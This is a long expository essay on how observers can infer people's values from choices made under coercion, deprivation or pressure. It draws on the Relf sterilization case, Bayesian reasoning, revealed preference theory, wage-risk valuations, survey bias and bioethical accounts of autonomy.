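# Inferring a person's values from choices made under constraint or pressure

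## What a choice can show about a person's values

People learn much about what others value from the choices they make. Doctors rely on this when they interpret a signed consent form, and economists when they study what people buy. The inference is simplest when someone had several decent alternatives and nobody was pressuring them. It is harder when people choose under threat, in poverty, or with a parent at their hospital bedside, or when they have spent years getting used to the little available to them.

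Two patients can sign the same consent form for sterilization for different reasons. One has wanted the operation for years. The other signs because a doctor has told her that she will lose her welfare benefits if she doesn't. The United States had both kinds of patient in the early 1970s. In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that more than 16 percent of married couples aged 20 to 39 had had a sterilization. Presumably many of them wanted it. But the court also found undisputed evidence that an unknown number of poor people had agreed under threat of losing federal benefits. One woman's doctor refused to treat her unless she had her tubes tied after giving birth. Someone who saw only the signed forms could not have told the willing patients from the threatened ones.

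### Values, preferences and the conditions of choice

A value here is something a person holds to be important and would, on reflection, want to guide their choices, such as keeping a religious faith or having a large family. A preference is narrower, a ranking of one option above another that may or may not reflect a value. *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff, 2022) describes how people usually form an overall preference by weighing their values, with some sense of how much of one to give up for another. In Raskoff's example, a diner named Alex finds pancakes tastier and oatmeal healthier. She prefers the oatmeal if the difference in health matters more to her than the difference in taste. She might still order the pancakes out of weakness of will, so even a free choice may not show how a person weighs their values.

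A person's option set is the alternatives they knew of and could actually take when choosing. A constraint is anything, intended or not, that removes options or makes them too difficult or harmful to take, such as an illness or the lack of a clinic. Pressure is a penalty or reward that other people attach to a choice or statement. Strong pressure is also a constraint. The threatened patient could refuse in principle, but the consequences might be more than she could bear.

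### Working back from the choice

Psychologists have a formal account of how an observer gets from a choice to the preference behind it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, start from a model of how people choose, which gives the probability of each choice for someone with given preferences. The observer then runs the model backwards using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With W for "the person wants this", C for the choice and K for the conditions (the options and the pressure), the rule is:

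P(W | C, K) = P(C | W, K) × P(W) / [P(C | W, K) × P(W) + P(C | not W, K) × P(not W)]

P(W) is the observer's estimate, before seeing the choice, of the probability that the person wants the thing. How much the choice changes that estimate depends on how likely someone who wants the thing would be to make it, compared with someone who doesn't, *under the same conditions*. If those two probabilities are close, the choice hardly changes the estimate.

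Some invented figures for the consent form show how much the conditions matter. In this example, 500 of every 1,000 patients want the operation, meaning that they would choose it if nobody attached a penalty to refusing. Without a threat, 90 percent of the patients who want the operation sign, and so do 10 percent of those who don't. Under threat, the rates rise to 99 percent and 90 percent.

| | Sign | Refuse |
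|---|---|---|
| Free, want the operation | 450 | 50 |
| Free, do not want it | 50 | 450 |
| Threatened, want the operation | 495 | 5 |
| Threatened, do not want it | 450 | 50 |

Of the 500 free patients who sign, 450 want the operation, so a free signature raises the probability that a patient wants it from 50 percent to 90. Of the 945 threatened patients who sign, 495 want it, or about 52 percent, so a threatened signature is nearly worthless as evidence. It barely changes an observer's estimate, whatever that estimate was beforehand. An observer who began at 20 percent would end just under 22.

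Refusal under threat, by contrast, lowers the probability that a patient wants the operation to about 9 percent. Of every 1,000 threatened patients, 55 refuse, and only 5 of those want it. Katie Relf, one of the plaintiffs in the 1974 case, escaped sterilization by locking herself in her room, which clearly showed that she didn't want it. But the 9 percent figure depends heavily on only 1 percent of willing patients refusing. Some people who have nothing against the surgery refuse because they resent being threatened. If 5 percent of willing patients did so, a refusal would leave a one-in-three chance that the patient wanted the operation.

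A free refusal already lowers the probability to 10 percent on the original figures, so the threat adds little evidence about whether the patient wants the operation. Refusing under threat is better evidence of how strongly she objects, because it shows what she was prepared to lose. Jern and Kemp (2011), in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, studied this with bags of candy. In their model, taking a single candy and passing up a bag of three is strong evidence that the chooser likes that candy, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence of liking what is in it. They put eight similar comparisons to 160 people online, and in all eight the average judgment leaned the way the model predicted. They then replaced the candies with painful electric shocks and asked which of two people found a particular shock more *tolerable*. That is often the better question to ask about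 a constrained choice, because someone who picks the least bad of several bad options has shown what they can put up with and may like none of them.

The most common mistake is to consider how probable the behavior would be if the person had a certain disposition, but not how probable it would be otherwise. Jern and colleagues describe this error, which psychologists call pseudo-diagnostic inference. In the consent form example, willing patients sign 99 percent of the time under threat and 90 percent of the time when free, so an observer who considered only willing patients would wrongly trust the coerced signature more. In one of the choices that Jern and colleagues used, someone takes four candies over one. Almost anybody would, so the choice is poor evidence that the person likes any particular candy in the pile.

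A signature given under threat still shows that the patient prefers having the operation and keeping her benefits to avoiding the operation and losing them. This is a real preference, but not the one a signature on a consent form normally indicates.

### Evidence and authority

What a choice shows about a person's values is a separate question from whether others must respect it. The two are easy to confuse because a freely signed consent form tends to settle both. DeGrazia and Millum (2021) distinguish them in *Autonomy*. A competent adult has the right to decide what others may do to her body, and she exercises that right by giving valid consent. She may still choose badly by her own standards, as when someone consents to a lip piercing and later regrets it.

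A person's choice may have authority even when it is poor evidence of her interests. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) favors an integrity view, on which the right to decide protects people's capacity to shape a life around their own values, even when they use it poorly. He rejects what he calls the evidentiary view, on which we respect people's decisions because they generally know their own interests better than anyone else does. The counterexamples to that view are hard to answer. Smokers who wish they didn't smoke are still entitled to smoke, and a patient who gives up treatment so that somebody else can have it isn't trying to serve her own interests. English law also recognizes the authority of a choice without requiring such evidence. According to the Court of Appeal in *Re T* (1992), a competent adult's right to choose holds whether the reasons are "rational, irrational,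 unknown or even non-existent".

A choice can therefore bind other people even when they can learn very little from it about the chooser's values. DeGrazia and Millum describe a surgeon who honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation. Nearly everyone in that position signs the consent form, so an observer learns little from the signature about how the patient weighs a long life against a comfortable one. The signing rates for patients with each priority could easily be 99 and 90 percent, as in the earlier example of the threatened patient. Yet the surgeon did not create the danger, and the consent is valid. How much a choice reveals depends on how bad the alternative is, but the choice's authority also depends on who made the alternative bad and whether they had any right to.

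*Consent Under Pressure* (Millum 2013) adapts a case from the clinical literature. Mr. R is blind and has severe depression that medication has not helped. His psychiatrist recommends electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a seizure with an electric current. Mr. R confides that the treatment terrifies him, but that his family will stop looking after him at home unless he has it. Millum thinks his consent may be valid, depending on the details, since the family may be within their rights. If the consent is valid, the psychiatrist could lawfully and properly act on Mr. R's signature, even though it gives almost no clue to how he sees the treatment and what he said in confidence is much better evidence.

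Sometimes a person has no overall preference before choosing. Raskoff calls a decision a hard choice when a person prefers each option in some respect but neither overall. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option would make an indifferent person prefer it, whereas someone torn between medicine and philosophy might still be torn if doctors earned 1 percent more. On Raskoff's account, a person facing a hard choice settles the preference by choosing. The choice deserves respect and may be a good guide to what the person will value afterwards, but it does not show that the person already ranked one option above the other.

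A choice can also show what a person prefers without being valid consent. In another of Millum's cases, a man threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist cannot prevent the beating, and the woman tells the tattooist that she would rather have the tattoo. Millum argues that her consent is invalid because the man has taken over a decision that belonged to her. She still clearly prefers the tattoo to the beating, and the tattooist may act on that preference if doing so is a reasonable joint decision for the woman and the tattooist.

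Other philosophers dispute the claim that such consent is invalid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent can be valid despite a third party's threat, provided the person receiving the consent offers every option they owe and no autonomy-reducing option they have a duty not to offer. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, considers a man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened him. The threat caused him to agree, yet he plainly owes the fee. Enoch explains this by arguing that people always consent to one thing rather than another, never to a thing in isolation. Choices seem to be evidence of a person's values in the same contrastive way. Whether or not the agreement binds him, the man's choice shows that he prefers paying a bodyguard to being beaten, but not that he would want a bodyguard if he were safer.

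The judges in *Re T* had to consider evidence and authority together. Miss T's mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusion. In July 1992 Miss T was in hospital, 34 weeks pregnant, with a serious chest infection and on a narcotic painkiller. Only weeks earlier, she had told her father that she was not a Jehovah's Witness. After some time alone with her mother, she unexpectedly told a nurse that she did not want a transfusion. That night, after more time alone with her mother, she repeated this and signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her.

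Miss T's refusals are weak evidence of faith, because a sick daughter who did not share the belief but wanted to please her mother seems fairly likely to have made them too. The hospital's notes are slight evidence that she did have some faith, since they recorded that she was an ex-Witness who kept certain beliefs. The trial judge found that her mother's influence had contributed to the decision but that it was still voluntary. According to a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the appeal judges held the refusal invalid because it rested on her mother's persuasion, but it would have stood had she been a Witness herself. Evidence about her values therefore mattered to whether the refusal had authority, because it helped show whose decision it was. The Independent reported that doctors would in future have to make sure that a refusal was genuine and free of undue influence,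 and go to court if in doubt.

### Where the inference can fail

Five links connect a person's values to an observer's conclusion about them, and the first is the person's options. The observer has to know which options the person had and was aware of. If a woman agrees to sterilization because no clinic near her supplies contraceptives, her choice does not show that she prefers sterilization to the pill. Even very young children have some grasp of this. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, 20-month-old infants watched someone take five toys of one type from a container, and inferred a preference when the picks did not look like a random sample of the contents.

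An institution can sometimes remove the pressure that makes a choice weak evidence of a person's values. The court in *Relf* ordered that patients be told at the outset that they could not lose federal benefits by refusing sterilization, and that the same guarantee appear prominently at the top of the consent form. If patients believe the guarantee, signing rates should move back towards those of patients who are not under pressure, and a signature becomes better evidence of what a patient values.

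It is harder to correct for how preferences form. Bayes' rule as written above treats P(W) as fixed before the choice, but years of deprivation may have changed what a person wants. An observer could then identify the preference correctly and still be wrong about what the person would value on reflection. The fourth link is reporting. People can misstate what they want for the same reasons they sign for things they don't want, and Mr. R might not have admitted his terror with his family in the room.

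Finally, the inference depends on the observer, who supplies the starting estimate and both of the probabilities that go with the choice. Observers allow for some constraints more readily than others. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), adults judging why someone had taken the worse of two toys allowed for physical obstacles and ignorance, but not for rules of ownership. Children usually recognize that taking the only thing available is weak evidence of liking it. But when the choice fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll, most of the 246 children in *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* took it as evidence of a preference, even though there had been nothing else to choose. A welfare official who already believed that poor women want small families could make the same mistake when reading signed forms.

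## What economists infer from purchases, jobs and survey answers

Economists have a precise method for inferring preferences from choices, and it assumes that the analyst knows what else the person could have chosen. They call a ranking inferred this way a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), economists at the time explained demand by utility, a number for how well an option satisfies a person, but many of them thought nobody could measure utility. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that relied only on observable behavior.

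When a shopper buys one bundle of goods although she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she must not also buy the second bundle when she could have afforded the first.

### A shopper and a hidden ration

Suppose a shopper buys rice and milk on two days, and the prices change overnight.

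| | Rice, per kilo | Milk, per liter | She buys | She spends | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 kilo of rice, 2 liters of milk | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 kilos of rice, 1 liter of milk | $5 | $4 |

On each day, she could have bought the other day's bundle and had a dollar left. Her choices therefore reveal a preference for each bundle over the other, which violates the axiom. An analyst might conclude that she is confused, or that her tastes changed overnight.

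But suppose the shop was rationing milk on Tuesday, one liter to a customer, and the analyst didn't know. The shopper couldn't have bought Monday's bundle on Tuesday, because it has two liters of milk, so her Tuesday purchase doesn't show which bundle she prefers. Only her Monday purchase does, and it shows that she prefers Monday's bundle, so her choices are no longer inconsistent. Both purchases fit someone who maximizes rice × milk⁴ and so cares far more about milk than about rice. Without the ration, such a shopper would have spent Tuesday's $5 on four liters of milk and half a kilo of rice.

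The contradiction gave the analyst a reason to look for a ration. Someone who saw only Tuesday's purchase would have had no such warning and would have ranked the two bundles the wrong way round. An analyst would also be misled without warning if the ration never lifted. The shopper would then buy three kilos of rice and one liter of milk on Monday, and two kilos and one liter on Tuesday. Those choices satisfy the axiom, but they make her look like somebody who wants one liter of milk whatever it costs, when she would like several. A consistency test can expose a constraint that comes and goes, but it may miss one that is always there.

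The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it can miss a shopper whose choices form a longer cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to cover these cycles in 1950. Analysts only ever have a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test one. His theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that the purchases fit a consumer who maximizes a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no revealed preference cycle that includes a strict preference.

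Afriat's proof also shows how to build such a function. Seror (2023), in *The Priced Survey Methodology*, sets out the inequalities involved. The analyst looks for a utility number U for each purchase, and a positive number λ for how much an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at the time, such that for every pair of purchases k and l:

U(k) ≤ U(l) + λ(l) × [cost of bundle k at prices l − cost of bundle l at prices l]

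In the example without the ration, Monday's bundle would have cost a dollar less on Tuesday than the bundle the shopper bought. The inequality then requires U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday). By the same reasoning, U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − λ(Monday). Each bundle would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible, so no utility function fits.

Economists also measure how inconsistent a set of choices is. The usual score, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, is roughly the share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper scores 80 percent, because on both days she spent $5 and the bundle she passed up would have cost $4. A perfect score shows only that some utility function fits the data, not that the function describes what is good for her. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) quotes Samuelson's warning that nothing in his 1938 paper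 touched on the problem of welfare, except to reveal how confused the traditional theory was.

### Commitments, manners and beliefs

Amartya Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) is the best-known criticism of reading too much into choices. Sen complains that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe her choices, interests, welfare and idea of what ought to happen (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He distinguishes three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). A person acts from sympathy if she helps a stranger because the sight of suffering upsets her, and she feels better for having helped. She acts from commitment if she helps because it is right, even though she expects to end up worse off. Sen concludes that a choice may be a "compromise among a variety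 of considerations", of which personal welfare is only one (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

This weakens inferences about welfare more than inferences about values, since a commitment is itself a value. But someone trying to infer values still can't tell from a purchase which motive produced it.

Sen later added that what people choose can depend on the menu. A polite guest who sees one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse when a second apple is added, which breaks the usual rules of consistency even though she has behaved sensibly. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory struggles with this because it starts from the choices themselves, whereas the older theory of utility judges choices against a goal that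 the person is pursuing. An analyst who records only the fruit she takes will see a contradiction unless he knows that, by her manners, taking the *last* apple is a different act from taking one of two. The norm limits her choice much as the milk ration limits a shopper's, but it is unwritten.

Fear can also lead people to make choices that don't reflect their values. *Private and Public Preferences* points out that someone who joins a riot shows that they prefer rioting to not rioting, but they may not want a change of government and may have joined only because they thought it was dangerous to stay out.

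In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023), Daniel Hausman defends his long-held view that revealed preference theory is untenable, because choices reveal preferences only to an observer who knows what the chooser believed. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, two men are eating at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent is there because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who sees only where they eat would attribute the same preference to both.

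Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) grants that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. On this account, Tony chose among the restaurants he thought were open, which didn't include Pizza Vesuvio. This lets Thoma keep treating preferences as patterns in choice without saying anything about the motives behind them. The definition of an option set in this report also allows for beliefs.

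It is doubtful that motives stay out of the analysis. Beck discusses Thoma's rule that the description of an option should include any feature that would change the person's choice if she believed it was present. In one of Thoma's examples, a woman drinks coffee for the taste but switches to tea before an important meeting to keep calm. An analyst who watched her only on ordinary days would conclude that she always prefers coffee. To describe her options correctly, he would have to find out that meetings matter to her, which Beck already counts as information about her motives.

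In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma argues that economists should describe options in whatever detail captures people's behavior, and only then ask which mental states explain the pattern. Thoma expects the explanation will usually be attitudes to particular aspects of the options, not an overall ranking. That seems right for anyone mainly interested in values. On Hausman's account, a preference already combines everything the person finds relevant apart from beliefs and constraints, so an observer has to separate out the values. On Thoma's account, the observer starts with a pattern of behavior that still needs explaining. Both accounts require the observer to learn what the person believed and could do, which purchase records don't show.

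### When choices change with the context

Economists also face the problem that people's choices can depend on how the options are worded. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Of those told that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. In a second group, told that 400 people would die under the same program, 22 percent chose it. At least half of the participants would apparently have changed their answer with the wording, so it is unclear which program they preferred.

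Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that would let economists keep using choices in such cases. The economist first sets aside choices based on a misunderstanding, such as when a visitor to Britain looks the wrong way and steps into the road. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If people's choice between two programs changes with the wording, and neither wording misleads them, the rule doesn't rank the programs. Bernheim considers it honest to leave them unranked, but this means the rule gives economists the least guidance in the cases where choices vary most.

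Another problem with the rule is that it screens choices for mistakes but not for pressure. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if it conflicts with the information the person had and she would have chosen differently had she understood her options. A patient who agrees to sterilization to keep her benefits may understand her options, so the rule would not exclude her choice. An economist who counted the benefits as part of her options would avoid a false conclusion, but nothing in the test for mistakes prompts this.

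Other behavioral economists try to work out what people would choose if they were free of bias, and treat those hypothetical choices as revealing their true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist takes for granted that the inner agent is rational and attributes every inconsistency to the shell.

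DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* recounts a dispute that centers on Joe, an imaginary man choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Hausman supposes that Joe cares about his health and looks, regrets his sugar binges, and so truly prefers the fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity, and give these more weight in front of the cake than in front of the mirror. To say that he truly prefers fruit, an economist has to assume that Joe thinks clearly at the mirror but not in the cafeteria, and nothing in his choices shows that.

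I find no good answer to this in the choices alone.

DesRoches looks instead at what Joe is committed to. If Joe's concern for his health is stable, and he cares about it and endorses it on reflection, DesRoches calls a preference for fruit that follows from it a values-based preference. This is close to the sense of "value" used here. DesRoches also concedes that such a preference may never show up in what Joe chooses, so we would have to learn about his commitment in another way.

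The objection about Joe is weaker when we ask what a threatened person would choose without the threat. Here we imagine changing her options but not her psychology, so we don't need to assume an inner rational agent. The difficulty returns when deprivation has shaped what she wants, because removing the constraint today wouldn't give her the tastes she might have had without it.

Economists have recently begun to state openly the value judgments in such disputes. One is that a single ranking of what is good for a person holds in every context. Another is that whatever she chooses in a given context is best for her there. An economist can't hold both when a person's choices vary with context. Economists who want to correct people's biases keep the first. Robert Sugden, who thinks economists should care about people's opportunities and let people look after their own welfare, keeps something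 like the second.

A weaker principle is to defer to a person's choice only if she knows about the influences on it that she would consider irrelevant. This rules out choices swayed by hidden marketing tricks, but knowledge can be only part of the test, because an addict may know exactly what is driving him and a threatened patient certainly does.

A third principle is that an option can be better for someone only if she would choose it in at least one context. This seems harmless if hypothetical contexts are included. But if an analyst counted only the contexts on record, an option could never count as better for people who had never had the chance to choose it.

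### Wages for risky jobs

Governments use choices about work to put a price on safety. The figure they want is the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Then:

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

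Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, one extra death is likely each year, and together they receive $10 million for bearing that risk. Each worker is paid for accepting a small added risk, and none has agreed to die for $10 million. In practice, economists compare many workers and try to adjust for differences in education, experience and features of the job other than risk.

The standard theory behind the figure says what it depends on. Let w be a worker's wage, p her risk of death, u(w) her utility if she lives and v her utility if she dies. The extra pay that would just compensate her for a small increase in risk, per unit of risk, is:

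[u(w) − v] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

The numerator is what she would lose by dying. In the denominator, u′(w) is the utility one more dollar would bring her. Suppose two workers face the same risk and would lose the same amount by dying, but an extra dollar brings one of them twice as much utility because she is poor. Her figure would be half the other's, but this doesn't mean she cares half as much about staying alive.

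The inference is even less reliable when workers have few alternatives. Suppose a worker takes the risky job for a premium of only $200. If she could have had the safe job, she has shown that she would accept the risk for $200, which puts her figure at no more than $2 million. But if the safe employer wasn't hiring and her alternative was unemployment, with $15,000 a year less income, she has shown only that she would accept the risk for $15,000, and her figure could be anything up to $150 million. The wage data look the same in both cases, so an analyst who wrongly assumes that the safe job was available will report $2 million and see no sign of the error.

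If employers shut a group of workers out of safe jobs altogether, the risky jobs left to them may pay less than the safe ones. If they pay $500 less, the formula gives minus $5 million, as if these workers would pay to put themselves in danger. An analyst can tell from a negative result that something is wrong, as with the broken axiom in the ration example, but not from a low positive one. A government that applied that low figure to safety rules would protect these workers least.

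Workers' beliefs about the risk also matter. A worker who takes the $200 believing the risk is 1 in 50,000 is trading money for safety at a rate of $10 million per expected death, five times what the analyst would calculate from the true risk.

One remedy is to ask workers how they came to take the job. Edelman imagines Janet, who says she works at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman would ask what she looked for in her search. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have found many, and the job expresses her values. If she was desperate for any job that would feed her family, she should have found fewer options, and the job reflects her situation more than her values.

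The question is a good one, but the test seems unreliable. Janet's list might be short because there were few jobs in town, and wanting to feed one's children is surely a value, no matter how desperate the search for work. An analyst could still learn from her answers which jobs she thought she could get, which her wage doesn't show.

### Answers to surveys

Surveys let economists ask about options people have never had. A researcher can offer a worker in a one-employer town an imaginary safe job, or ask patients about a treatment that doesn't exist yet. Economists call the ranking from these answers a stated preference. The drawback is that respondents don't have to pay for what they say they want.

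People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that measured both amounts. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was about 1.35, so in a typical study people said they would pay $135 for something they actually paid $100 for. Some studies found far larger gaps. Moral questions may be especially prone to this bias. *Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 experiment that found a significant gap for a morally important public good but none for a morally neutral private one. The experimenters suspected that this was because people wanted to think well of themselves.

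A common countermeasure is a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents about the bias before they answer and asks them to choose as if the money were real. Smeele and colleagues tested one in the Netherlands with 651 people. Respondents chose between policies for making more donor organs usable, each described by deaths on the waiting list, quality of life after transplantation and the increase in everyone's monthly health premium. One group saw no script, a second read it, and a third read it and answered a follow-up question.

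Without the script, people were willing to pay €3.72 a month for every 100 deaths avoided, and €21.09 to raise patients' quality of life from moderate to good. The script lowered the amount for 100 lives by €0.93, or a quarter, and by €1.33 in the group with the follow-up question. It had no detectable effect on the amount for quality of life. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a few euros, but the study would probably have detected a fall of a quarter, which is more than €5.

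Taken literally, the two amounts mean that respondents without the script valued better health for transplant patients as much as preventing about 570 deaths. Perhaps they did, but it seems at least as likely that they found a change from "moderate" to "good" easier to respond to than a change in a number.

The script also affected what Smeele and colleagues call taboo trade-offs, in which a policy saves money but leads to more deaths or worse health. Without the script, religious respondents would pay €6.69 a month more than the non-religious to avoid such trade-offs. With it, the non-religious would pay more, by under €2. The religious respondents' figure fell from €3.79 to −€0.57 with the script alone, but the same model implies that the non-religious figure rose by nearly as much, from −€2.90 to about €1.40. Smeele and colleagues conclude that the script brought down an inflated figure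 among religious people and left the others largely unaffected. But a script that only removed exaggeration shouldn't raise anyone's figure by that much, although estimates for groups this small are imprecise.

Nobody can say whether the lower amounts for saving lives are closer to the truth, because there were no real payments to compare them with, as Smeele and colleagues acknowledge. The script may have corrected an exaggeration, but it may also have led people to think that lower answers were better. Asking people to think about what else they could do with the money makes their answers reflect their budgets. Those answers better predict what people would pay, but someone who can't spare €10 a month may care about the waiting list as much as anyone.

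Seror tries to make survey answers more like real choices by having respondents spend tokens from a limited budget. They fill in the same survey several times. After the first round, each question starts from an extreme answer, and respondents spend tokens to move away from it. The number of tokens needed changes between rounds, so Seror can test the answers for consistency in the same way as purchases of rice and milk. In a trial with 100 people and two questions, about altruism and self-interest, the average consistency score was 92 percent. The ideal answers that Seror estimated from all the rounds seemed to differ from the ones people gave when no tokens were needed, but with so few participants that is only suggestive. Because a shopper on a permanent ration would score 100 percent, the high score can't settle which answers are closer to what people value.

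## When bioethics counts a choice as a person's own

A person can choose consistently without choosing for herself. Bioethicists call a choice autonomous when it counts as the person's own, and they have proposed several tests for autonomy. Most of these tests are meant to settle whether a doctor must act on a patient's choice, and passing one often implies very little about what the patient values.

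In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) compares designing a test for whether a choice is a person's own to walking a tightrope. If the test is too strict, people lose the right to make decisions that others ought to respect, and if it is too lax, patients come to harm through decisions that were not really their own.

### Intention, understanding and control

Under the best-known test, from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. Beauchamp also uses this test in an influential textbook with James Childress. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* (Soofi, 2022) explains that Beauchamp and Childress treat intention as all or nothing, because an act either matches the person's plan or doesn't. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees,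 and a patient needs only a substantial amount of each. The control can come from another person or from within, as in severe mental illness.

To apply the test, an observer has to find out what the patient understood and who or what was influencing her. The observer doesn't need to know anything about her values, which makes the test practical on a hospital ward but also means that passing it reveals little about what she values. For example, a man who understands what a tattoo is and gets one on a whim, with nobody urging him on, passes easily.

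DeGrazia and Millum add that the person must have decided, or been able to decide, in light of her own values. But someone who could have consulted her values and didn't would still meet this condition.

Control is the hardest of the three conditions to judge. The philosopher Rebecca Walker, whose argument Pugh discusses, points out that love or a moral commitment can make a person feel she has no alternative, yet such choices are among the most clearly autonomous. Beauchamp and Childress list controlling influences, such as coercion and manipulation, but Pugh objects that they don't explain what makes an influence controlling.

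People judge whether a choice is free differently in different settings, without explaining why. Bloche (1996), in *Beyond Autonomy*, notes that doctors routinely recommend treatments and nobody thinks this undermines the patient's consent. Since the early 1970s, however, genetic counselors have avoided giving opinions about whether to have children, and some supporters of that policy think such advice interferes with free choice. Many people also believe that prisoners are under too much pressure to consent freely to medical research, but that a desperately ill prisoner can consent to treatment.

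### Endorsement, history and reasons

On Harry Frankfurt's theory, whether a choice is a person's own depends on how she views her motives. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt uses "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. Pugh illustrates the idea with two drug addicts. Jane hates her craving and wants her desire to stop to move her instead. Beatrice is glad of her craving and would bring it back if it faded. On Frankfurt's theory, Beatrice's drug-taking is her own and Jane's is not. An observer would have to learn what each woman thinks of her craving to see this difference, because both take the drug.

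Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who defended the integrity view) developed a similar account. According to *Ecological preferences and patient autonomy* (Salloch, 2024), Gerald Dworkin first required people to identify with the influences that motivate them, and later required only the capacity to ask whether to identify with them. Identifying with a motive means endorsing it, but a person can meet the later requirement without ever having thought about her motive.

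The main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order volitions need some authority of their own. If that authority comes from a third-order desire, the third-order desire needs authority too, and so on without end. If it doesn't come from a higher-order desire, it is unclear why second-order volitions represent the person's own view. Frankfurt concedes that people can form them capriciously. So although endorsement is better evidence of a value than a bare choice, it doesn't show that the person would stand by her motive after thinking about it.

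John Christman's test concerns how a person came to have a motive. In its first version, a desire counted as her own only if she would not have resisted the process that gave it to her. That seems too strict, since a pianist whose parents bullied her into practicing may now love playing for its own sake. In the revised version, we imagine the person reflecting without distortion on a desire or value, under a variety of conditions and knowing how she acquired it. The desire or value fails the test if she would feel and judge that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life.

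She would, on reflection, want to keep a value that passed this test. But an observer can rarely apply the test with confidence, because he would need an accurate history of the value and would have to predict what she would think in conditions that may never arise.

Philosophers who think autonomy depends on how a person acquired their values often cite Alfred Mele's story of Beth and Ann. Brainwashers secretly replace the values of Beth, an unproductive philosopher, with those of her hardworking colleague Ann. Beth now loves her work and approves of it when she reflects. Mele denies that the new values are autonomously hers. Pugh rejects the demand for a particular kind of history and admits that his own theory can't explain why such wholesale manipulation would undermine autonomy. On either view, Beth's long hours at her desk are good evidence of what she values now, but poor evidence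 of what she would have valued without the brainwashing.

Pugh's own test, which is based on reasons, requires that the person hold no irrational beliefs about information that matters to her decision. She must also endorse her motive because of beliefs that would, if true, give her reason to act on it, and this endorsement must fit with her other preferences and beliefs. The choice doesn't have to be the best by her own standards. A man who thinks time with his family slightly more valuable than a medical career can still autonomously choose medicine, because he has sufficient reason for either. Pugh also keeps conditions against deception, manipulation and coercion.

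Pugh applies his test to Isobel, a widow of 60 with pneumonia. A short course of antibiotics should cure her, and her doctors expect her to live at least another ten years, but she refuses them because she is tired of life. On Beauchamp and Childress's test, the doctors would check that she understands the consequences and that nothing is controlling her. Pugh would also want them to ask *why* she is tired of life. If she has been lonely since her husband died, they might ask whether she has thought about a befriending scheme. If she has considered one and can explain her refusal in terms of her own values, they should respect it. By then they would know a good deal about her values, but mostly from the conversation rather than the refusal.

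### Values that come from other people

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people acquire most of their values from others. Zimmerman (2017), in *Public Health and Autonomy*, quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's view that relationships with parents, teachers and friends, not isolation, enable people to be autonomous. He also credits Marina Oshana and others with the point that the outside world makes genuine choice possible. On this approach, an observer has to consider a person's circumstances as well as her state of mind.

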